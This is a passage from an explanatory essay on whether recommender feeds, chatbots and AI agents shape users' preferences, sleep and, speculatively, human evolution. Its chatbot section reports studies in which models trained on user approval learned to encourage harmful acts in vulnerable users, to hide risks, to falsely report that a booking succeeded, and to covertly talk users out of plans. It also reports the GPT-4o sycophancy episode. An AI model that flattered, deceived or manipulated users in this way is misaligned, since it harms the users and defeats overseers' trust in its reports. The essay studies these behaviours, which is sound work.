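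Discovery can also be unwelcome. Ana wanted to be asleep by eleven. A system that learns which clips keep her up is right about her behaviour, but what it has learned works against what she wants on reflection. Luo and colleagues measured viewing and left users' welfare as an open question. They did not measure sleep, which matters for the claim that recommenders affect the body.

To test whether users had changed or only the system had, a platform could erase part of what the system had learned. At the end of such a campaign, it would randomly choose half of the exposed users and remove that week's data from the profiles and models that rank their videos. If the extra viewing came from what the system had learned, it should stop in this half and continue in the other. If it continued in both, the users themselves would have changed.

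That would still not distinguish new tastes from new information. To separate them, researchers could divide people into three groups for several months. One group would get a feed that favours restoration videos, one a neutral feed, and one the same neutral feed plus a short sampler of every kind of video on offer. At the end, all three groups would see the sampler and then choose freely from the same fixed menu.

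| What the feed did | Expected choices once everyone has seen the sampler |
|---|---|
| Only told people that restoration videos exist | All three groups choose alike |
| Changed what people like | The first group still chooses restoration more often, or gives up things it used to like |

The second sign in the bottom row would be especially informative because Ana knew about Spanish lessons from the start. If she values them less than similar people who never had the restoration feed, it cannot be because she has just discovered them. Repeating the choice after a month without the app would show whether the difference lasts. A sampler might be too brief for tastes that take time to acquire, so a small remaining difference would be hard to interpret. Still, the sampler equalises what people know, a step missing from zdgroff's proposed experiment.

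The X experiment comes closer to showing a change in people, because its main results come from a survey. A recommender did not choose the survey's questions about Ukraine, so a better match between posts and readers cannot by itself explain why the answers differed. Those answers could have changed because people heard new claims, even if they still cared about the same things. The shift in policy priorities is closer to a change in preference, but someone who has just read a lot about crime may also rank it higher without valuing safety any more than before. Researchers could test how far the change depends on continuing to see such posts by returning people to the chronological feed, asking a random half to unfollow the accounts they had added during the experiment, and surveying everyone again some months later.

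Outsiders can run some of these tests, but not the one that requires erasing a platform's data. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rare.

### Leaving a feed or correcting it

Any user of X could have chosen the chronological tab, but switching to it did not change people's opinions. Switching may come too late for someone who suspects the feed has already influenced them, though the chronological tab could still protect someone who has never used the algorithmic feed.

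Quitting a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In 2020, researchers had some Facebook and Instagram users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. This appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence they had set in advance. These findings fit the idea that the supply of posts matters more than their order. People may also replace one feed with another. According to Iyer, users moved to chronological feeds in the Meta study spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

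A person may also want a platform gone and still have good reason to stay on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with real incentives on this question with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The usual way to value a product is to find out how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both platforms benefited their users. But the measure ignores how other people's use harms those without an account, who may, for example, miss what their friends are talking about. Once the researchers counted this harm, the estimated benefit became negative.

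An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose Ana rates her life at 0 if nobody has the app, −5 if she and her friends all have it, and −25 if only her friends do. If she alone left, her rating would fall by 20, so she stays, and by the usual measure the app is worth 20 to her. Yet she and every friend with the same ratings would each be better off by 5 if the app did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. In the working-paper version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

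People in such a trap have kept part of their control. They notice that something is wrong and judge it by their own standards, but they have no way to act on that judgement by themselves. The trap can also arise without a recommender system. A messaging service that shows messages strictly in order could hold people in the same way. The study therefore helps explain why people stay on a platform they dislike, but it gives no evidence that the feed made them want to stay.

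Some people might prefer to keep the platform and change the ranking, and Piccardi and colleagues' extension shows that outside software can do this. Stanford (2025), which led the work, suggested that such tools might one day let users control their own algorithms. The extension removed most hostile posts from view without significantly changing how much time people spent on X or how often they shared posts, so a platform would be less likely to lose money by offering something similar. However, the extension works only in a desktop browser, adds about three seconds when the feed first loads, and has to send the feed to an outside server for scoring.

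The researchers chose the setting for each participant, so the experiment did not test whether people would use such a control or how they would set it. Some might choose to see more of the posts that make them angry. Users would also have to notice that their feed needed correcting. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they noticed no effect, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

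The sleep campaign shows that a platform can also misjudge its own corrections. The platform could tell that the campaign had increased late-night viewing because it had kept a randomly chosen comparison group and followed both groups for two months. Without that group, the increase would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in viewing. A user who began staying up later after the campaign had no comparable way to find out why.

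## Do chatbots trained on user approval also shape their users?

A feed can influence people only through existing items, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each person. Training that rewards approval or return visits can therefore favour any wording that produces them.

### From choosing items to writing them

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, as each predicted response did in the formula that ranked Ana's videos.

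*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its replies, a signal chosen partly because it correlates with long-term measures such as retention. The paper lists other signals that would fit its method, including whether a user comes back the next day. A chatbot trained on next-day returns would have much the same objective as Kuaishou's system for increasing return visits, and so the same kind of incentive to influence its users.

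Suppose that Ana tells a chatbot she has skipped Spanish again. One possible reply suggests five minutes of practice now, and another tells her she has earned a rest. In this invented example, the first reply scores 0.8 on a quality signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval 20%, the first reply gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.64. If each makes up half, the second does, 0.70 to 0.65. The second reply is rewarded more whenever approval makes up more than 40%, even if no engineer wanted the chatbot to flatter anyone.

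### When ratings steer the training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user approval could produce. They started with a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards well-rated conversations and away from badly rated ones.

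In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Few real people would reward such advice, so the researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users do so. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

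Another setting comes closer to the theory of influence incentives. Simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. More generally, they decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the experiments show what training on such ratings can do but not how often real people give them.

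Real users encountered a milder version of the problem five months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

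Before the release, a small live test suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The incident is good evidence that user approval can make a commercial chatbot more flattering, but OpenAI did not measure whether a few days of flattery changed its users.

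Since then, some developers have become more careful about how they use approval. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when live tests look good. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chat models already in public use, found that predictions of thumbs-up ratings were too easy to exploit to be used directly in reinforcement learning. For example, people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so the predictions favour flattery. The team now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies. This puts less pressure on the model to flatter, but approval still affects which replies rank highest.

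### Conversations that users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to read and classify the conversations so that people's chats stayed private. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

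They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe category, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In one pattern, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In another, it wrote people's romantic messages for them, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending.

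Rates were much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%.

"Potential" describes a conversation that could cause harm, whether or not it did. The paper compares this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands, but may use that power entirely as the patient would wish. Likewise, someone who has Claude write a break-up message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what they meant. Researchers would need to know what the person values to tell whether they did, which a transcript seldom shows.

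The researchers therefore also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because they exclude anyone who never noticed the harm or never came back to mention it. But the study had no comparison group. Someone who believes they are being followed may have believed it before opening Claude, and users most often sought confirmation and then built on it.

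To see whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were above average even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Companies that use low ratings to detect harm may therefore miss harm that users don't recognise.

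This doesn't mean that Claude's training rewards such conversations. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. When they selected the reply the model ranked highest from up to 32 options, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. Selecting by raw ratings might have made them more common.

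In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from new models, from changes in what people were willing to discuss, or from changes in who left ratings.

### Does quiet influence add up?

The third claim behind the fear is that changes last and accumulate. Suppose that each exposure moves someone's opinion by d, and that a fraction r of any existing shift survives until the next exposure. After n exposures the total shift is

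d + rd + r²d + … + rⁿ⁻¹d = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

Small influences can add up to a large one only if most of each shift lasts until the next exposure. Over many exposures, the total approaches 10d if r is 0.9, but only about 1.1d if r is 0.1.

In one recent experiment, almost none of the chatbots' influence on users lasted. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

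After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how closely they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted the average rating for social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from the average for personal values, such as achievement and independence. Compared with the readers, people who had chatted moved towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The session typically took less than half an hour.

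The instructions didn't mention any values, so a chatbot can shift people's priorities without anyone intending it. However, the chats took a few minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may account for some of the shift. A short-lived effect could still matter to someone who asks about a job offer and accepts it before the effect fades. But if the effect fades this quickly in daily life too, it won't build up from one week to the next.

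Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the accumulation claim more directly. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot serving 1,422 of them had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to add a sentence or two whenever there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation.

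Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers had randomly chosen 632 of them to have a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About four in five of the 632 answered the survey and had that conversation.

| Change in the direction argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
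| Attitude index (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the vote was indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on the broader index barely met the researchers' threshold for significance.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects to everyday matters such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. They then added an economic news story and a set of economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered it.

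The covert arguments also had little effect on the people they reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved those people's opinions by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Passing mentions are probably too weak to persuade people. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

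Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. In an unplanned analysis, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose chats had offered one in the previous week. This is consistent with the influence fading, although the groups may have differed in other ways. Some people noticed the influence. The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

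Open persuasion can be much stronger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that language models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. AI still moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

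The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. In another of their experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

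Most of the effect on opinions faded here too. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is small but real, and nobody has tested whether such effects would add up over many conversations. Some effects hold up well over shorter periods. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot presented social media favourably to people paid to discuss it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

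The eight-week experiment is strong evidence against one version of the accumulation claim, in which a company secretly adds an instruction to a chatbot and users' opinions drift in the intended direction over a couple of months. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and increased exposure partway through, but still found very little effect. Because slow, unnoticed influence should have appeared in this kind of setting, the result is also a reason to doubt such influence more generally.

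The experiment does not rule out larger effects under other conditions. People in the covert group had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so it is a weak test of what hundreds would do. The researchers had tuned the instruction to make the chatbot bring up the subject often and naturally, but not to make it change minds. The chatbot also did not learn from its successes, whereas a system with an incentive to influence users might. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small.

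A chatbot can flatter users in every reply, but it needs a relevant conversation to argue about basic income. Users often start conversations about personal matters themselves, for example by asking whether a partner is manipulative. A feed doesn't have to wait for users to raise a topic, which may partly explain why seven weeks of X's algorithm shifted political opinions further. Sharma and colleagues show that the personal conversations happen, but not that they have lasting effects on people. An experiment like the eight-week one, with personal advice in place of basic income, could help show whether they do.

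### When the system makes the choice

Personal agents can act directly, while a chatbot that only gives advice has to influence a person to affect what they do. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that a user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half.

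If Ana asks an agent to find her a Spanish course, it could book one that suits its training objective better than it suits her, without changing her preferences. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by including actions taken on a person's behalf when they assess whether that person's actions fit their values.

In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an agent was supposed to book tickets, but its booking tool failed, and users could not see this. They gave poor ratings when the agent admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the agent learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That would be harder to catch, because people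 who stay at home may think it was their own decision, whereas they would discover the lie when they arrived without a ticket.

Agents would also change what the data mean. When Ana watched fourteen restoration videos, the log at least recorded her own choices. If an agent books her course and she doesn't cancel it, a company might record that as approval, although she may never have compared it with other courses. Later versions of the agent trained on such records would learn partly from the choices of earlier versions.

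Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by comparing replies to the same prompts. An agent's purchases and emails also leave records, and a user may notice a wrong booking more easily than a gradual change in their tastes. But a receipt doesn't list the options the agent didn't choose.

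## Could recommendation systems change human biology?

A recommender could affect a living person's body by changing their sleep, attention or habits. It could affect later generations by changing who has children, and so which genes become more common. It could also advise people choosing drugs, embryos or gene edits. Experiments support some effects on habits and night-time phone use. Researchers have proposed theories about genetic effects and measured rates of evolution, but no known study has measured a recommender changing how common a gene variant is.

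### Sleep, attention and habit

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the sleep-reminder campaign, in which a small change in ranking raised late-night viewing by 14.75%. But Luo and colleagues measured viewing rather than sleep, and the people who watched more might have been awake anyway.

Other experiments interrupt the habit of opening the apps. *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, tested three interventions on young people. In one, an app asked participants a question every fifth time they opened social media. The interventions halved participants' tendency to use social media during school hours and gave them nearly 16 more minutes of uninterrupted time at night. The effects were larger among heavy users and people with less self-control.

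Sixteen minutes may matter, because researchers quoted by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) say that earlier studies associated as little as 10 to 15 minutes of extra sleep with better thinking and mental health. But this is a correlation, and time without a phone is not necessarily time asleep. The researchers' own study of teenagers' night-time phone use was also correlational and did not measure sleep directly.

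In *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, Ananthakrishnan and Agarwal followed nearly 7,000 Americans who started using TikTok. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes in people's behaviour after they joined with changes in other people's behaviour over the same period. Heavy users spent an extra 221 minutes a week on their phones, even after cutting back on games and other social media. According to the Foster School of Business, the heaviest users were those who spent more than 30 minutes a day on the app, or at least 210 minutes a week. A large increase in that group is unsurprising and does not show how a typical user is affected. People also choose when to download an app, and may do so when they have more free time.

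A British government trial restricted social media for teenagers in 309 households for a month. One group could use each app for 15 minutes a day, another had a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, and a third had no social media apps. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that all three groups described better sleep, mood and concentration, though many teenagers felt cut off from friends. The trial had no unrestricted group and the teenagers rated themselves, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

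The Danish and British interventions changed access to whole apps, including messages from friends, so they do not isolate the effect of recommendations. Researchers could isolate it by giving people the same app with different rankings and recording their sleep with a wearable device.

### How quickly could selection change people?

Ana's lost sleep does not change the genes she would pass on to a child. For natural selection to act on a trait, people must differ in that trait, the differences must be partly genetic, and people with different versions of the trait must have different numbers of children or have them at different ages.

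In *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2024, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, considered how AI might affect this process. In an article for general readers, republished by Worldcrunch, he compares it to the domestication of dogs. When wolves began to live near people, people killed or chased away the more reactive ones. This left tamer wolves, although nobody had set out to breed dogs.

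Brooks suggests that AI that remembers things for people might favour smaller brains, which would make births safer. He also suggests that artificial companions might make people more solitary, or more wary of anyone they meet through a screen. He compares social media to a partner species that has become a parasite, because it began as a useful way to keep in touch but now takes time people need for sleep and company. He says such predictions carry "the very strong possibility of being wrong", and he considers genetic change a less immediate concern than AI's direct effects on people alive today.

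One of his predictions runs against the fear of losing control. If feeds affect who survives and has children, people may evolve a stronger ability to resist them. The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how long this would take:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of genes. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

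Suppose people have two children on average, and someone one standard deviation more susceptible to late-night feeds has 0.1 fewer. Parents are then on average 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 standard deviations less susceptible than the population, which is the size of S. If h² is 0.4, susceptibility falls by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation takes 50 generations, or about 1,400 years at 28 years per generation.

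If the app affects only a fifth of the population, S falls to 0.01 and the same change takes about 7,000 years. The pressure would also have to keep the same direction throughout, but recommenders can change within a year. Kuaishou described two versions of its new recommender in 2025.

Ordinary training gives a recommender almost no incentive to change the next generation's genes. If a system discounts rewards by 1% a day, a reward 28 years away counts for less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of the same reward today. Any genetic change would be a side effect of optimizing for engagement now.

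### A measured rate from Iceland

Selection is already changing the human gene pool at a measurable rate. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of about 620,000 genetic markers, each weighted by its association with years of schooling in samples that excluded Icelanders. The score explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling among Icelanders.

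People with higher scores tended to have children later and to have slightly fewer of them. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Dividing these by the average number of children, 2.84 for women and 2.73 for men, gives selection differentials of about −0.030 and −0.020. Children inherit half of their genes from each parent, so the average score changes by the mean of the two, about −0.025 per generation. This figure needs no adjustment for heritability because the score is based entirely on genes.

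A generation is nearly 29 years, so that is a fall of about 0.009 units per decade. People with high scores also tend to have children later, which slows the spread of their genes. Including this effect, Kong and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.010 units per decade, or one unit in 1,000 years. They estimated that the full genetic component of schooling, most of which the score does not capture, could be falling by 0.028 units per decade.

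Changes in people's surroundings can affect IQ scores much faster than genetic change. On the same assumptions, the genetic decline would lower IQ by about 0.3 points per decade, while an earlier analysis found that scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978. Many researchers attribute that rise to social and technological change. A feed that influenced schooling or reading could likewise have a large effect within a few years, long before any genetic effect was detectable.

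Recommenders can't have caused most of the Icelandic trend. Kong and colleagues analysed the families of people born by 1975, most of whom would have started having children before dating apps existed. To detect a recommender's effect, researchers would have to separate it from selection that was already happening.

A recommender might affect selection by changing when certain people start families, even if it didn't change how many children they wanted. In Iceland, the score was negatively correlated with the number of children, but the correlation disappeared when births to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger were excluded.

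The Icelandic results also show that the breeder's equation can give wrong predictions. Men with higher genetic scores had fewer children, but men with more schooling did not, so applying the equation to men's schooling would have predicted no decline. Selection also varies between societies and between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. These effects can partly cancel in their children, who inherit genes from both parents.

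### Do dating platforms change who has children?

Dating platforms are the recommenders most directly connected to reproduction, because they rank possible partners. Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, point out that people in small ancestral groups might have met a few dozen potential partners in a lifetime. An app can show someone hundreds within days. It also removes information that people would get in person, such as scent and the opinions of trusted friends, and leaves mostly pictures and self-descriptions. Goetz and colleagues ask whether people treat this limited information as unreliable or give it extra weight because they have nothing else.

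Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) argue in *The sterile society* that dating platforms focus attention on a few visible traits, such as looks and wealth. At a school or workplace, people can watch one another in many situations before attraction develops. If Yong and colleagues are right, kindness or reliability might matter less in determining who gets a first date. It is unclear whether these traits would also matter less in determining who becomes a parent, because both papers rely on what is known about partner choice and do not measure births caused by a platform's ranking.

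Changing who pairs with whom does not by itself change how common each version of a gene is. For example, if a gene has two equally common versions, A and a, then under random pairing a quarter of people are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. Suppose an app then pairs everyone with someone of their own type, and every couple has two children. AA couples have only AA children, aa couples have only aa children, and the children of Aa couples are a quarter AA, half Aa and a quarter aa. In the next generation, 37.5% of people are AA, 25% are Aa and 37.5% are aa. The two versions are still equally common, but more people carry two copies of the same one.

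This matters for health because some diseases appear only in people with two copies of a faulty gene. It is also easier to undo than a change in gene frequency. If people went back to pairing at random, this gene's original proportions would return in one generation. The app would change the frequency of A only if it affected how many children people have or when they have them, for example by leaving some people without a partner for longer.

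### Choosing an embryo from a ranked list

Deliberate selection could change human genes much faster than a side effect of dating could. Couples who have fertility treatment often produce several embryos. Clinics can take a few cells from each and test the DNA before choosing which one to transfer to the womb. Tests for abnormal chromosomes and single-gene diseases are well established. Newer polygenic screening ranks embryos using scores similar to the Icelandic one. By 2025, American companies including Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling it, and some offered predictions of intelligence. Professional bodies in medical genetics had advised that it was not ready for clinical use.

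Suppose a couple choose among five embryos by the Icelandic score alone. If parents pair at random, the standard deviation among full siblings is about 0.71 of the population's. The highest of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82 units. Natural selection in Iceland, at 0.010 units per decade, would take about 800 years to move the population's average that far.

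The gain for the child would be small, however. In Iceland, each unit of the score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points, so 0.82 units would predict about 3 points. The real gain would probably be lower, because such scores also reflect advantages of the families people grow up in.

The effect on a population depends on how many parents take part and whether they make similar choices. If 1% of births followed such a selection, the average score would rise by 0.008 units in a generation, less than it fell in a decade in Iceland. If half of births did, it would rise by 0.41 units, more than ten times the Icelandic decline per generation.

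An embryo report is a kind of recommendation. If one of Ana's embryos has a lower predicted risk of heart disease and another a lower risk of depression, software that ranks them has to weight the two risks, as the video app weighted likes and shares. If a million couples used the same weights, the company that set them would influence which traits became more common. Their choices might also change traits that nobody was selecting for. In Iceland, for instance, people with higher education scores tended to smoke less and weigh less for their height.

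A company that recommends embryos to parents would have to wait decades to learn how healthy the children are as adults. It would know much sooner which embryo the parents chose and whether they were satisfied. Training a system on those early signals would reward it for influencing the parents, whether or not its advice was good for their children.

One hypothesis is that people could be persuaded, step by step, to consent to changes in human biology. Recommenders would first change what people admire or tolerate. Other systems would then suggest drugs, embryos or gene edits that fit the new tastes. People who want little are easier to satisfy, so a system scored on satisfaction, or whoever controlled it, might favour changes that made people want less. Early users might choose the changes out of conviction, and later ones because everyone else seemed to be choosing them.

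Consent would be a weak safeguard, as it was in Iceman's story about CelestAI, because people can be manipulated into giving it, as fraud victims are. Parents would be deciding for children who could not be asked, and those children might approve of the result because it had shaped their standards. Someone born with a chosen genome would also have no earlier self to return to, unlike Bob, who could return to his old self when the recommender that made him a conspiracy theorist stopped.

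The hypothesis requires technology well beyond what has been demonstrated. Embryo selection is limited to gene combinations that the couple could have produced anyway. Larger changes would need gene editing, but most of the traits in question depend on thousands of genetic variants with small, poorly understood effects. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Existing drugs can change mood or attention, but people can usually stop taking them, and their children do not inherit the effects. Nobody has yet shown that a recommender steered people towards any of these choices against their considered wishes.

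### Could people and their devices evolve as one?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a different route, in which selection would act on people and their devices together. His 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, starts from events in which separate organisms became parts of a new individual. Plant and animal cells, for example, descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. One partner's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live alone.

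Selection can act on such partnerships if they differ, if the differences affect how many new partnerships each one produces, and if the new ones resemble the old. Rainey argues that outside conditions can supply these properties before the partners evolve a way to reproduce together. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

In a laboratory experiment that illustrates the idea, researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and used samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. The faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds when the researchers chose the survivors at random, but the mix lasted when they kept the communities closest to an even mix. Their rule had made each community survive or die as a whole, even though neither kind of bacterium had evolved to cooperate.

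For people, the equivalent rule would be that everyone must have an AI device and children receive copies of their parents' devices. Suppose Ana's assistant has learned over thirty years how to manage her sleep, friendships and money. Her daughter would inherit half of Ana's genes and a copy of that assistant. If some pairings of person and assistant led to more children than others, those pairings would become more common. Over time, people might come to depend on the devices, and the rule might no longer need enforcing.

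The software could change much faster than the people. A copied assistant would pass on what it learned during a parent's lifetime, which genes cannot do. The people would still evolve at about the rate given by the breeder's equation.

Rainey notes that parents already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions. This inheritance is weak because children soon choose their own apps. Selection between families also depends on differences between their assistants. A large recommender learns from all its users together, and its company can replace the model for everyone at once. Such an update would remove much of the difference between Ana's assistant and her neighbour's.

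*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes large AI systems that persist and improve through retraining but have no offspring. Such systems could change which people have children, but they would not form a joint individual with humans. That would require AI lineages that reproduce and become tied to human ones, or AI that children reliably inherit from their parents. Of these kinds of AI, today's recommenders most closely resemble the persistent systems.

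Rainey also warns that people might not control a joint human-AI individual, even though they created the AI. Mitochondria lost most of their genes as they became a subordinate part of the cell, and humans could end up in a similar position. In 2023 he worried that states or religious groups might alter the inherited algorithms to serve their own goals. Michael Hochberg, his occasional co-author, is less worried. He says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that becoming part of such an individual would not be "necessarily threatening", since the parts in earlier transitions also lost some autonomy and the resulting forms of life were more stable, but this offers little reassurance to people who value that autonomy.

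The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey's later paper sets out conditions for such a transition but does not predict that it will happen. Inheritance is the easiest condition to check. If Ana's daughter starts with a new assistant that has learned nothing from her mother's, selection has no joint lineage of people and assistants to act on, even if both assistants are the same brand.

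## How could influence on individuals become a loss of control for society?

The fifth claim behind the fear is that influence on individuals spreads to whole societies. Culture is a quicker route for this than biology. Ana's daughter will inherit her mother's genes, but she will also pick up a language, manners and ideas about what is worth wanting, which can change within a few years.

A recommender can influence many people without moving society as a whole, because pushes in different directions cancel out. Suppose it gives each of a billion people two pushes, one that everybody shares and one specific to that person, which varies between people by one standard deviation. The personal pushes would nearly cancel out, typically leaving an average of about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003 standard deviations. A shared push of 0.01 would be about 300 times as large, although no single user could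 detect it. An incentive to influence users could produce a shared push if one kind of user is more profitable than others, but a feedback loop that only amplifies each person's existing tastes mostly would not.

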